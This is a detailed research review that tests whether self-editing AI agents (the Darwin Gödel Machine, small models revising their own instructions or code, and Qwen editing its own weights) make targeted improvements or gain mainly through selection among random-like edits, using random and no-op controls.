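In October 2026, Rong He used DGM's public logs to measure the directedness of individual edits. An edit's directedness is 1 if the child agent solves the failed task that prompted the edit, or 0 if it doesn't, minus the share of the parent's other failed tasks that the child solves.

Suppose a parent fails 31 tasks and o1 reads the log of one of them. If the child solves that task and 3 of the other 30, directedness is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it solves 3 of the other 30 but not the one o1 read about, directedness is −0.1. Directedness compares tasks for the same child, so general improvement across tasks doesn't raise it.

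This works as a test because DGM draws the task at random. If people or models picked the failures, they might pick easy ones, which a child would fix more often anyway. With a random draw, if the chosen failure had no influence on the edit, the child is no more likely to fix it than any of the parent's other failures. If the child solves 4 of the 31, the chance that the drawn task is among them is 4/31, or 13%. Adding up these chances over all edits gives the number of repairs to expect if the choice of failure made no difference. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, which tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus.

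The logs contain 145 edits that started from a failed task and produced a working child that DGM tested on that task. By chance, 16.4 of these children should have solved the task they were tested on, but only 12 did.

| Run | Edits | Repairs expected by chance | Actual repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full DGM | 23 | 2.8 | 0 |
| SWE-bench, fixed editor | 15 | 1.4 | 2 |
| SWE-bench, no archive | 19 | 1.2 | 1 |
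| Polyglot, full DGM | 53 | 6.9 | 6 |
| Polyglot, fixed editor | 16 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Polyglot, no archive | 19 | 2.5 | 2 |

Child agents solved 8.3% of the failed tasks that had prompted their edits and 11.6% of the other tasks their parents had failed. The difference is −3.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 2.0. In the run that reached 50% on SWE-bench, none of the 23 edits led the child to solve the task that had prompted the edit.

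An edit might fail to fix the task it targeted but help with similar ones. He found no sign that children did better on other failures in the same programming language or code repository. On Polyglot, children fixed failures in the same language 6.0 points more often than other failures, but choosing the target task at random would have given a 5.4-point difference.

### The e-value as a bet

The 145 edits in DGM aren't independent, because the result of one edit affects which agent becomes the next parent and which failures that agent still has. An ordinary significance test would treat them as independent, so He's main test uses an e-value, which stays valid under this kind of dependence.

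An e-value works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, edit after edit, that the child will solve the drawn task. Let *q* be the share of the parent's failures that the child solves, counting the drawn one, and let *y* be 1 if it solves the drawn task and 0 if not. After each edit, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

1 + *λ*(*y* − *q*),

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. With *λ* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, a repair multiplies the money by 1.45 and a miss multiplies it by 0.95. If the choice of failure makes no difference, repairs come 10% of the time and the average factor is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1, so the bet is fair. Ten edits with one repair would leave the gambler with 91 cents, and ten edits with three repairs would leave $2.13.

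Nobody can expect to profit from a series of fair bets, even if each bet depends on the last. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so evidence at the usual 5% level requires an e-value of at least 20. Averaged over 20 values of *λ*, the gambler ended with $0.15, an e-value of 0.15.

A low e-value doesn't by itself show that directedness is absent, since a weak test would also give one. He calculated that a simpler test, which ignores the dependence between edits, would detect a real advantage of 6 points 72% of the time, 8 points 89% of the time and 10 points 96% of the time. The e-value is probably less sensitive than that test. Ten points would have nearly doubled the repair rate, so an advantage that large would have been hard to miss, but one of a point or two could easily have gone undetected.

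### General edits and named goals

One could object that DGM prompts o1 to propose something general rather than a targeted repair. He replies that an edit that removes the cause of one failure should still fix that failure more often than it fixes a randomly chosen failure, unless all the failures have the same cause.

An edit that helps all failures equally has a directedness of zero, however useful it is. Early in the main SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three failures from two repositories with the same proposal, a tool for editing a range of lines. SICA wrote itself much the same tool early on. Anyone who knows about coding agents might suggest it without reading a log, and it should help with nearly every task. So He's result means that the particular failure had no detectable influence on what got fixed, but the edits could still be good. The measure can detect such influence, as it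 did in He's controlled experiments with small models.

DGM's general goals offer another test, because the designers specified the problem to fix. These goals at first seem to have worked perfectly. All eight working children that were produced under the empty-patch goal and tested on at least 50 tasks submitted fewer empty patches than their parents. All six produced under the goal of staying within the context limit, the amount of text the model can take in at once, hit that limit less often.

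But those 14 children came from 59 attempts. Across all attempts, and after adjusting for which parents could receive each goal, the two goals raised the chance of a working child with less of the targeted problem by 10 and 3 percentage points, neither significantly. The context goal produced a well-tested working child in only 18% of attempts, compared with 40% for other edits. The goals also didn't improve the overall score, which changed by an average of 0.34 points after edits with a named goal and 0.33 after o1's own proposals.

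### Simulating edits that average zero

In the main SWE-bench run, edits raised the score by an average of 1.1 points. A typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The score changes had a standard deviation of 7.2 points over 39 children, so a 95% interval for the average runs from about −1.2 to 3.4 points. The average change was −0.7 points with the fixed editor and +0.1 without the archive.

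He then asked whether DGM's selection could have produced its rising score if the true average effect of its edits had been exactly zero. The answer depends on how much of the 7.2-point spread is real rather than noise. Without the archive, the spread of score changes from parent to child was only 3.3 points, and He treats all of this as evaluation noise. Each change is the difference between two single tests, so the noise in one test is 3.3/√2 = 2.3 points. The real spread of DGM's edits is then √(7.2² − 3.3²) = 6.4 points. The same calculation gives 6.1 points for the fixed editor and zero for the no-archive run.

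The simulation of the main run works as follows:

1. Put one agent in the archive.
2. Sample a parent with DGM's weights.
3. Decide by lot whether the edit produces a working agent, at the rate seen in the real run.
4. If it does, draw the edit's true effect from a distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Effects shrink as the score approaches 100%.
5. Score the child as its true quality plus noise of 2.3 points.
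6. Archive it by DGM's rules, repeat until the run is over, and note the highest score.

He simulated each of the three SWE-bench runs 2,000 times, with that run's own parameters and rules.

| Run | Simulated best score, median | Middle 90% of simulations | Real best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Fixed editor | 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.59 | 0.39 |
| No archive | 0.24 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.23 |

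Scores rise in the simulation because DGM builds on its lucky edits. If one edit takes a 20% agent to 26% and another takes it to 14%, the first child gets about three times the weight of the second when DGM next samples a parent. Good edits therefore accumulate in a line of descent, and most bad ones are never built on. Five gains of 6 points in the same line raise the score from 20% to 50%.

The bottom row is effectively a no-op control. The effects of its edits have no spread, so every child is as good as its parent, and the score rises from 0.20 to 0.24 only because it is the best of about two dozen noisy tests. Noise alone therefore raises the best score by about 4 points here, while edits with real effects that average zero raise it by about 30.

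### How much the simulation explains

The simulation's parameters come from the same runs it reproduces, so the close match in the table is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The match shows that selection among edits with no average effect can produce a rise like DGM's, but not that it caused DGM's rise. The real average effect could have been a point or two above zero, which would add up over several generations. It may also be slightly higher than the average in the logs, because DGM favours parents with high scores, and some of those scores were high by luck.

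The no-archive run limits how large the average effect can be, since it has no selection on score. If its edits had a real spread of 2 points, an average gain above about 0.45 points per edit would usually have taken the run past its actual best of 23.3%. But this limit applies only to that run's edits, which seem to have been different. A chain of about 25 edits that each moved the score by 6.4 points in a random direction would usually have climbed well above 23% at some point. Lack of selection therefore doesn't fully explain why the no-archive run stalled. Its edits also had smaller effects, for reasons that aren't clear from the logs, and the simulation includes this difference as an assumption.

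In the original ablation, the gap between the full system and the fixed editor was 11 points. If real runs vary as widely as the simulated ones in the table, two single runs could easily differ by that much by chance.

Real runs may vary less than the simulated ones. The final score has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points in the simulated main run, but only 2.3 points across the three real Polyglot runs. If the standard deviation for Polyglot were also 8.5 points, three runs would agree that closely only about 7% of the time. This weakly suggests that the scores depended on something more consistent than lucky edits, though Polyglot is a different benchmark from the one in the main run.

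These edits are not random code, even if their average effect is zero. o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them using their general knowledge, and both the spread of the edits' effects and the rate of working child agents come from those model-written changes. Testing how far selection gets without that knowledge would require running DGM with a random editor. Both models also date from 2024, and stronger ones might make edits that help on average.

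### More children that work

Self-editing did produce working agents clearly more often than the fixed editor. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every edit. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%. Zhang and colleagues' own count for SWE-bench is similar, at 51.3% and 32.5%.

The gap grew as the SWE-bench runs went on. Self-editing rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second, while the fixed editor fell from 42% to 23%. Across both benchmarks, when the parent's score was 10 points higher, the fixed editor's odds of producing a working child were about 60% lower, while the odds under self-editing were slightly higher. The gap should widen like this if an agent becomes a better editor by editing itself.

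One possible reason is the starting agent's crude file tool, which has to rewrite a whole file to change one line. This becomes riskier as the agents' code grows, and later agents have better tools. Nobody has tested this explanation. Self-editing alone is also not enough, because the no-archive agents edited themselves too and only 32.5% of their attempts worked. Those agents hardly improved, so they may never have become better editors.

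The advantage comes from having more working children, not better ones. He found no sign that better agents make better edits, and the average change fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. But with 80 attempts, 49% viability gives about 39 children to select from, while 33% gives about 26. The two simulations use almost the same spread of effects, so most of the difference between their medians, 0.51 and 0.44, comes from those extra children. This kind of progress is limited because viability can't exceed 100%. Raising viability from 43% to 100% would multiply the number of working children by 2.3.

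## Small models revising their own instructions and helper code

In DGM's logs, the failure that o1 read had no detectable influence on which failures the edit fixed. Logs can't show what would have happened if o1 had read a different failure, so He also ran two controlled studies in which small open-weight models revised their own instructions or code. Seeing a failure often helped the editor fix that failure, but the agent's overall score rose mainly where many failures shared a fixable cause.

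### Planted errors in a short instruction text

In the first study, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, followed a short instruction text to answer 180 reasoning questions, 30 from each of six categories of the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The same model also edited the text, writing a brief diagnosis and then a complete new version. It was prompted to keep the instructions general and preserve the rules on answer format.

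There were two parents. The clean instructions told the agent to reason briefly, finish with a line starting "Answer:" and give option letters for multiple-choice questions. With these it got 79.4% right. For the other parent, He added three bad rules:

- Round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Accuracy on arithmetic fell from 80% to 27%.
- Write counts in words. Accuracy on counting fell from 90% to zero, because the answer key used digits.
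- Answer navigation questions with "Returns" or "Does not return". The agent ignored this rule, so it did no harm.

With the planted errors, the agent scored 53.3%. The bad rules accounted for 51 of its 84 failures.

The editor received one randomly drawn failure with the correct answer, the name of a weak category, or only the current instructions. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, and how many children beat their parent. No selection rule discarded children that scored worse.

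| What the editor saw | Clean instructions | Beat the parent | Planted errors | Beat the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | −19.0 | 4 of 27 | +5.4 | 21 of 28 |
| A weak category's name | −38.4 | 0 of 6 | −1.2 | 3 of 6 |
| Nothing | −35.4 | 0 of 3 | −12.4 | 1 of 4 |

Showing the editor a failure gave the best average for both parents. With the clean instructions, though, a no-op edit would have beaten all three editors, because re-scoring the unchanged parent reproduced its original result on every question.

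The editor given a failure scored 16 points higher than the editor given no feedback on the clean instructions, and 18 points higher on the instructions with planted errors. Feedback therefore seems to have helped about equally in both cases, though the editor without it produced only three children in the first case and four in the second.

The edits also responded to the failure shown. With the clean instructions, children fixed that failure 52% of the time and the parent's other failures 27% of the time. With planted errors, the figures were 61% and 24%.

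### Lost format rules

Both parents had a line that limited the reasoning to 150 words and specified the final "Answer:" line. When the instructions contained a bad rule, the editor usually changed that rule, and 24 of the 28 children that came from a planted-error failure kept the line word for word. When the instructions were clean, the editor usually rewrote everything, and only 9 of 27 children kept the line.

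The clean children that kept the line lost 4.9 points on average, and those that rewrote it lost 26.0. The editor decided whether to keep the line, so the comparison wasn't randomized, but the answers that went from right to wrong support the same explanation. There were 1,201 of these across the 27 children. The agent gave a different answer in 42% of them, and in the other 58% it hit the 512-token limit, used the wrong format or left out the answer line.

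When He gave the cut-off answers up to 512 more tokens and accepted other formats, the average loss fell from 19.0 to 9.8 points. About half of the loss therefore came from answers that were cut off or in a format the scoring didn't accept.

Full rewrites can also ruin much longer texts. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose accumulated notes shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single rewrite. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

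### Repairs minus breakages

An edit's effect on the score depends on how many failures it repairs and how many correct answers it breaks:

net change = [*ρF* − *b*(*N* − *F*)] / *N*

Here *N* is the number of questions, *F* is the number the parent fails, *ρ* is the share of those failures that the edit repairs, and *b* is the share of correct answers that it breaks.

The clean parent failed 37 of 180 questions. Children that came from one of its failures repaired 28% of the 37, or about 10, and broke 31% of the 143 correct answers, or about 44, for a net loss of about 19 percentage points, (10 − 44)/180. The parent with planted errors failed 84 questions. Its children repaired 25% of those, or 21, and broke 11% of the 96 correct answers, or about 11, for a net gain of between 5 and 6 percentage points, (21 − 11)/180.

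The two groups had almost the same repair rates. The second group did better because its parent had more failures to repair and because it broke fewer correct answers. A better agent has fewer failures for an edit to repair and more correct answers for it to break, so at these repair rates the clean children could have broken at most 7% of correct answers without a loss, compared with 22% for the second group.

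He also breaks down the repair rate by cause:

*ρ* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*sπ*

The edit fixes each failure with probability *r*, whatever the cause. It also removes one cause, which produces a share *π* of the failures, and removing it fixes each of those with probability *s*.

Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 questions, and an edit breaks 3 of the 60 correct answers (5%). Let *r* be 0 and *s* be 1. The score falls by 2 points if the edit removes the cause of only one failure, and rises by 7 if it removes the cause of ten.

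Zhou and Cheng found their largest gain on LiveBench-Math, and it may have come from a shared cause like this, such as answers that hit the token limit. The prompt written from failures repaired 63.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones. The blind editor's prompt, after the same kind of three-question test, repaired 34.5% and broke 22.5%.

### The same failure or a similar one

The first study scored child agents on the same questions that supplied the feedback. The second used 180 questions for feedback, another 180 for selection and 240 for a held-out test. It tested Phi-4-mini as well as Qwen3-4B, which is similar in size, and each model edited itself. The instructions had seven modules, one general and one for each of the six categories, and the editor couldn't change the answer format.

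He wrote the analysis plan before collecting the data and intended to plant up to three errors. Of ten candidate rules, only rounding to the nearest ten did enough damage, so the second study had one planted error. The models mostly ignored rules that contradicted what they had learned, such as a rule to treat a week as six days.

For each target failure, the editor saw that failure, a different failure from the same category, or one from another category. The last two conditions are mismatched feedback. The editor either rewrote all the modules or changed only the module for the target's category. The table averages results over the clean and planted-error parents and shows held-out changes in percentage points.

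| Failure shown | What the editor could change | Qwen: target fixed | Qwen: held-out change | Phi: target fixed | Phi: held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target | Everything | 60% | +1.3 | 28% | +2.1 |
| Same category | Everything | 47% | +1.4 | 18% | +1.2 |
| Other category | Everything | 26% | +1.0 | 26% | +2.2 |
| The target | One module | 69% | +1.8 | 35% | −0.4 |
| Same category | One module | 41% | +1.6 | 32% | +0.6 |
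| Other category | One module | 31% | +1.9 | 29% | +2.1 |

Qwen fixed the target failure 20.0 percentage points more often when it was shown that failure than when it was shown another from the same category (95% interval 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi, the difference was 6.7 points and not significant.

This extra repair didn't carry over to the held-out test, where Qwen gained 1.0 to 1.9 points whichever failure it was shown. Similarly, Melcer and colleagues found that wrong answers did not significantly harm prompts.

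The second study didn't test an editor without feedback, so it can't show whether either kind of feedback was better than none. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) included that control in a program-repair experiment. Three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters retried 290 problems on which eight earlier attempts had failed. They solved 26 when given the failed program and its actual test results, 15 more than when given the same program with generic comments in the same layout. But they also solved 26 when they started afresh without seeing the failure. An editor given real feedback can therefore do better than one given generic comments, but no better than one given no feedback.

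### Choosing where to edit

Knowing where to edit helped Qwen even when the feedback was irrelevant. After Qwen saw a failure from another category, its full rewrites fixed 8% of the held-out questions that the rounding rule had broken, compared with 65% when it could edit only the arithmetic module.

In that comparison, the experimenter picked the module. He then let the editor choose one and compared the result with that from a randomly chosen module. Some runs also used screening, which allowed up to three attempts and kept the first child that scored no worse than its parent on the selection questions. Every editor saw the target failure. The table gives the average held-out change in points.

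| Method | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Random module, except the target's category | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Module for the target's category | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| Module chosen by the editor | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Rewrite everything, with screening | +1.9 | +3.7 |
| Module chosen by the editor, with screening | +3.7 | +3.2 |

Qwen scored 2.7 points higher when it chose which module to edit than when the module was chosen at random (interval 1.5 to 3.9). In both cases, Qwen read the failure and wrote the edit.

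The random choice also excluded the module for the target's category, which was often the most useful one to edit. A uniform draw would pick that module one time in seven, for an expected gain of about (6 × 1.0 + 2.6)/7 = 1.2 points. Qwen's lead would then be about 2.5 points, so the exclusion probably made little difference here.

Choosing where to edit did not clearly help Phi. It named the target's category about as often as Qwen did (66% vs. 63%), so its problem may have been the content of its edits. Locating a fault is harder in longer records of an agent's work. *VERSE* (2026) planted single faults in records of successful agent runs and found that reading a record revealed the kind of failure far more reliably than its location.

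### Whitespace variants as a no-op control

The whitespace-only variants described earlier changed these held-out scores by −0.4 to +1.7 points for Qwen and −1.7 to +4.2 points for Phi. All six of Phi's averages in the feedback table are within its range, and Qwen's highest average, 1.9, is only 0.2 points above its range.

Some of the differences may still be real. Each average in the feedback table comes from about 80 edits, so most of the random variation should cancel out, whereas each whitespace result comes from only one variant.

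But averaging doesn't help if the parent's exact wording happens to be unlucky, because almost any edit, of whatever kind, would then raise the score. Both ranges extend further above zero than below it, which may be a sign of this problem. Differences between two kinds of edit are safer to interpret than gains over the parent, because an unlucky parent would inflate the gains from both kinds.

Phi gained 4.2 points with the best whitespace variant, more than the average for any method in the table of edit locations. That variant was picked by its score on the held-out questions, so it would probably gain less on new ones. Some effects are still well outside the whitespace range. For example, on the parent with the rounding rule, Qwen's score rose 7.7 points when Qwen itself chose the module.

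### Bugs in a tool-using agent

He also tested an agent that answers questions about a shop's orders and products by writing short Python programs. The programs call five helper functions, and the editor can change both these functions and a short guide. One version of the agent had three planted bugs. Its helpers read only the first page of orders, used the subtotal instead of the amount paid, and left out the last day of a period.

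The editor, again Qwen3-4B, either rewrote everything or changed one part. To choose that part, the experimenter looked for the helper whose corrected version changed the agent's output on the target task. This gave the editor the bug's location, which it wouldn't normally have. If no helper qualified, the editor changed the guide.

Among editors that had seen the target failure, those that knew the location raised the held-out score by 11.2 points, and those that did full rewrites raised it by 4.4. Across all kinds of feedback, 186 of the 357 working rewrites (52%) were no-ops that reproduced the agent exactly.

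Those copies may explain most of the gap. Full rewrites gained 4.8 points on average across the three kinds of feedback. If the copies gained nothing, the rewrites that changed something gained about 10 points on average, close to the 9.6-point average for edits with a known location. The comparison is rough because the editor may have made changes mainly when the bug was easy to see.

When the location was known, the gain was 11.2 points after seeing the target failure, 11.1 after seeing another failure from the same family of tasks, and 6.6 after seeing one from a different family. Failures within a family often had the same cause, so either one could reveal it. This is the clearest case in the two studies of relevant feedback raising the held-out score.

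The agent without planted bugs also improved, by 9.8 points when the editor saw the target failure and knew the location. This agent had made systematic mistakes on its own, passing dates to a helper in the wrong form and comparing prices in dollars with prices in cents.

### Eight revisions in a row

The experiments so far made one edit at a time. Further experiments used Qwen in eight-step self-modification loops on the instruction text. At each step, the editor saw a random failure of the current agent, and the loop kept the edited agent if its score on the selection questions didn't drop. One version of the loop rewrote all of the instructions, and the other changed one module. GEPA had the same budget as the full-rewrite loop, 2,880 question evaluations. The table gives the average change in held-out score, in points.

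| Method | Runs per parent | Planted error | Clean instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, full rewrites | 8 | +14.5 | +0.4 |
| Loop, one module at a time | 8 | +13.3 | +0.6 |
| GEPA | 4 | +14.4 | −0.3 |

All three methods gained by removing the rounding rule, which had cut arithmetic accuracy on the feedback questions from 90% to 10%. Arithmetic was a sixth of the test, so removing the rule should raise the overall score by about 80/6 = 13 points. That is nearly all of the improvement, so there was little room for the methods to differ. Four GEPA runs are also too few to detect a small difference, since *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* found that GEPA's results vary by several points between random seeds.

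None of the loops included a control with mismatched feedback, which might have done fairly well too. Full rewrites prompted by a failure from another category fixed 8% of the questions that the rounding rule had caused the model to get wrong. If each such rewrite had an independent 8% chance of removing the rounding rule, at least one of eight rewrites would remove it 49% of the time (1 − 0.92⁸), and the selection rule would probably keep the improvement.

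### Why a shared cause helps, and what is missing

When many failures have one cause, the editor can work out what to fix from almost any of them. Fixing that cause also raises the score enough to outweigh some new errors and to stand out from noise. Removing the rounding rule added about 13 points, while fixing one isolated failure adds 0.6 points on 180 selection questions. A blind editor can read the same bad rule, but it has no evidence that the rule does harm.

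The editor still has to understand the failure. In the first study, the rule about writing counts in words caused nearly all of the counting failures, yet none of the 12 children shown such a failure stopped the rule's effect. In six cases, the diagnosis was that the agent had disobeyed the rule, but the agent had answered "five" as instructed and the answer key had "5". With a revision prompt that allowed changes to such rules, only 1 of 11 children stopped the rule's effect. A single coder classified the diagnoses. One passage of the paper identifies the coder as an AI assistant, and another identifies the coder as the author.

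*Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more damaging case. A starting prompt for GEPA made Qwen3-4B write its final answer before its reasoning. Correcting the order by hand raised accuracy on school maths problems from 23.8% to 85.6%. GEPA never identified the order as the problem, and its final prompt scored 13.5%. Liu and colleagues' own optimizer, which used a hand-written list of common causes of failure that covered this kind of fault, reached 87.6%.

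The studies by He don't prove that the benefit of informed edits depends on whether failures share a cause. The planted errors also lowered the parent's score, which left more failures to repair and fewer correct answers to break. The tool-using agent also differed from the instruction-following one in its tasks and in what the editor could change. A direct test would compare informed and blind edits on two equally accurate agents, one whose failures share a cause and one whose failures each have a different cause.

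## A model editing its own weights against a random sampler

A random edit is easier to define for a model's weights than for its code, because weights are numbers and a model will still run after almost any change to them. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues showed in a blog post that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can improve a much smaller model without any training, by reading its weights and rewriting a few of them, which they call weight-space programming. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had the small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, edit its own weights. They then had a random sampler make the edits instead, without calling any model, and kept the selection rule the same.

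### How Qwen edits itself

Qwen does two jobs in this loop. As the solver it answers mathematics questions, and as the editor it proposes changes to its own weights. One attempt goes like this:

1. The editor sees a list of 318 tensors, the arrays that hold the weights, with their names and shapes. It also sees how the solver did on some practice questions, including the correct answers to four of them.
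2. It picks one or two tensors. The system then shows it their mean and standard deviation, up to 64 of their values, and the norms (overall sizes) of their rows and columns.
3. It chooses a block of neighbouring entries, rows or columns, and an operation, such as setting the block to zero, multiplying it by a number or adding a number.
4. The system throws out proposals that repeat an earlier edit, change nothing or rescale a whole tensor. The rest count as valid edits.
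5. The solver answers two batches of practice questions with the edited weights. The loop keeps the edit if the total number of correct answers rises and neither batch gets worse.

After that, both the solver and the editor run on the new weights.

In the comparison with random search, the tensors were listed in random order, each batch had 32 questions, and one extra correct answer was enough. Each run had three rounds, with at most 4, 6 and 12 valid edits. Ling and colleagues used separate validation questions to pick the best round of each run and then the best of 24 runs, and ran the full test only on the winners.

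The acceptance test is easy to pass by luck. Qwen starts out solving about 12% of GSM8K questions, and its answers vary between tries. If those answers are independent, an edit that doesn't change its ability has about a 30% chance of passing the first time. In practice, over 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered the validation score.

### Replacing the editor with a sampler

The random sampler picks one tensor from the list, each equally likely, but a fifth of the time it picks two. It then draws a starting point, a block size between 1 and 131,072, an operation and a value. The operation can zero, scale or redraw the block, add a small number to it, fill it with a small number, or remove a direction from a matrix. Ling and colleagues paired each random run with a self-editing run and gave the random run the same number of valid edits in every round.

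The budgets therefore match in the number of valid edits but not in the number of proposals. Across all of Ling and colleagues' experiments, 69% of Qwen's proposals were invalid. These used model calls but no tests, so matching on valid edits doesn't account for how wasteful Qwen was as an editor.

The table gives the test accuracy of each method's best model, as chosen on the validation questions.

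| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| Self-editing | 31.9% | 17.3% |
| Random search, same number of valid edits | 32.8% | no improvement |
| Random search, about 70% more valid edits | | 13.6% |

On GSM8K, random search did as well as self-editing, and the full sets of runs also looked similar. On MATH-500, self-editing did better, even when random search was allowed more edits.

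The MATH-500 result is less secure than it looks in the table. Ling and colleagues ran two versions of the larger random search, and the second, with a wider choice of scale factors, reached only 7.5%. The best models from two batches of 24 self-editing runs scored 17.3% and 17.7%. Self-editing therefore found a clear improvement in both attempts, while random search did so in one of three. These results favour self-editing, but they come from only five searches.

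### 352 random edits, one at a time

Random search still selects and accumulates edits. To see what a single random edit does, Ling and colleagues drew 352 of them for each dataset, applied each one separately to the original model, and tested the edited model on 128 questions.

A no-op control for weights measured how far the score moves without any edits. The original model answered the questions again with new random seeds, which gave 45 or 46 changes in score, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was treated as noise.

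On GSM8K, 78 of the 352 edits fell below the noise range, 24 rose above it and 250 stayed inside. If no edit had any effect, about 5%, or 18, would land on each side. Many of the edits clearly did harm, but the 24 above the range are not many more than the 18 expected by chance. The upper limit is also rough because only two or three of the repeat runs lie above it, so anywhere from about 6 to 45 edits with no effect could have landed above it.

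The count alone therefore gives little evidence that any random edit helped, but the follow-up gives clearer evidence. Ling and colleagues re-scored the best eight edits on 512 other questions, then ran the winner on the full test. With that edit, which multiplied 4,096 weights of one convolution by −2, the model scored 22.3% on GSM8K. This was about 10 points above the original model, a gain far too large to be noise on 1,319 questions. On MATH-500, the best single edit doubled the original model's accuracy to 14.0%.

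These single edits help explain why random search failed on MATH-500 with the smaller budget. Self-editing used about 13 valid edits per run there, so 24 random runs with the same budget would make about 310 draws. If one random edit in 352 can double the score, 310 draws would include no such edit about 41% of the time. This estimate is rough because the two samplers differ slightly, but a failure with a probability near 41% is weak evidence against random search.

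The simpler of GPT-6 Astra's edits from the blog post sets 256 columns of a matrix to zero. In Ling and colleagues' tests, the edited model scored 22.0% on GSM8K and 13.8% on MATH-500, almost exactly the same as with the best single random edits. The stronger edit removes a direction that GPT-6 Astra computed from the model's internal activity, and it raised the scores to 66.9% and 49.5%. The sampler can't compute a direction that way, and none of the edits it found scored nearly as high.

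### The 61% result has no random arm

Qwen did far better with a second interface, which listed the tensors by layer, used 128 questions per batch and required three extra correct answers. Its best model scored 61.0% on GSM8K and 24.2% on MATH-500. Ling and colleagues had chosen six runs per dataset in advance to measure typical performance. On GSM8K, those runs gained an average of 24.7 points, more than the 20 points gained by the best random run with the first interface.

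Random search hasn't been run with the second interface, so it isn't clear how much of this gain to credit to Qwen. Qwen's reasons for its edits are also doubtful, because its choice of layer changed with the order of the list. The first layer received 62% of its valid edits when the list was in order and 2.9% when it was shuffled. All 15 models selected from the second interface had a change to the same tensor in the first layer, 16 numbers that set how quickly the influence of earlier text fades in that layer, while none of the nine models selected from the shuffled list did.

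In the edit that produced the 61.0% model, Qwen read that the mean of those 16 numbers was −1.979. It added −1.979 to all of them and multiplied part of a neighbouring tensor by −1.979. It explained that it was undoing a scaling by that amount, but it was applying one. Its whole explanation for another successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a practice answer.

The order of the list seems to have led Qwen to a good place to edit. If so, whoever ordered the list deserves part of the credit. A random arm for this interface should favour the first layer as strongly as Qwen did. It would also need a wider range, because the existing sampler never adds more than 1 in magnitude and could not have drawn the addition of −1.979.

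### A failure that many edits can fix

Random edits worked this well largely because Qwen often gets stuck repeating itself while reasoning. On about 90% of questions, the original model never finished within 32,000 tokens. Almost all the answers that edits corrected were ones the original had left unfinished.

In He's experiments with instruction texts, many failures also had one cause, a bad rounding rule, but only changing that rule could fix them. A repetition loop is much easier to break, and quite different disturbances can break it. Ling and colleagues suggest this may be why GPT-6 Astra failed to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeats itself. Random edits would probably do much worse on a model that finishes its answers but gets them wrong.

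### The frozen editor

Ling and colleagues also ran a frozen-editor arm, in which the original weights proposed every edit and only the solver changed. On average, these runs performed about the same as self-editing and random search, so letting the editor change too had no clear benefit.

Qwen's weight edits had little chance to make it a better editor. A run has only three rounds, and the useful edits mainly stop the solver from looping while it reasons. Qwen proposes edits with its reasoning mode turned off, so the editor may never have had that problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, self-editing raised the share of edits that worked, possibly because agents wrote themselves better tools, whereas Qwen's weight edits gave it no new tools.

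Longer runs didn't help the editor either. Over 12 continued runs of eight rounds each on MATH questions, the edits the loop kept didn't change validation accuracy on average. Some selected models did keep improving when Ling and colleagues continued them with the second interface, and one rose from 28.7% to 62.2% on GSM8K.

### Random controls in other weight-editing studies

*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's weight edits with random edits of the same size. The agent runs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and edits a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, so this isn't self-editing. One task was to name the emotion in a comment, scored by F1, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 1. The unedited model scored 0.100 on test data, the agent's three edits scored between 0.396 and 0.451, and random directions written into the same weights scored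 0.103.

On differential equations, the goal was to match the notation of the reference answers. The agent raised the score for this from 0.461 to between 0.551 and 0.590, while random edits left it between 0.457 and 0.468. The agent's edits brought the model's answers closer to the required notation but didn't help it solve more equations.

These controls show that a typical random edit does nothing, which was also true of most of the 352 edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B. They don't show what the best of many random edits would do, because Koltcov and colleagues drew only a few and didn't search among them. The size of the gap still suggests that a random search would do poorly here. Naming the right emotion takes a specific change to the weights, whereas many changes can break a loop. The hard part may have been choosing where to make the change. Koltcov and colleagues wrote a standard statistical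 classifier into the weights the agent had picked, without using a language model, and it scored 0.424.

*What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares edits programmed by language models with a random search. The language models wrote programs to edit the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, for instance to make it draw a green cat when asked for a cat. The random search drew from a family of edits that people had designed. Both methods tested 24 candidates per task and chose among them by the same rule.

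On the benchmark's main prompts, random search succeeded 75.0% of the time. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote without revision succeeded 73.6% of the time, and programs that Claude Opus 5.5 revised after seeing test results succeeded 74.3% of the time. On new scenes, written after all the edits were final, GPT-6 Astra's programs succeeded 37.7% of the time, compared with 32.0% for random search. Gao and colleagues treat the new-scene comparisons as exploratory. Random search started from human knowledge of which edits make sense, so a cruder sampler would probably have done worse.

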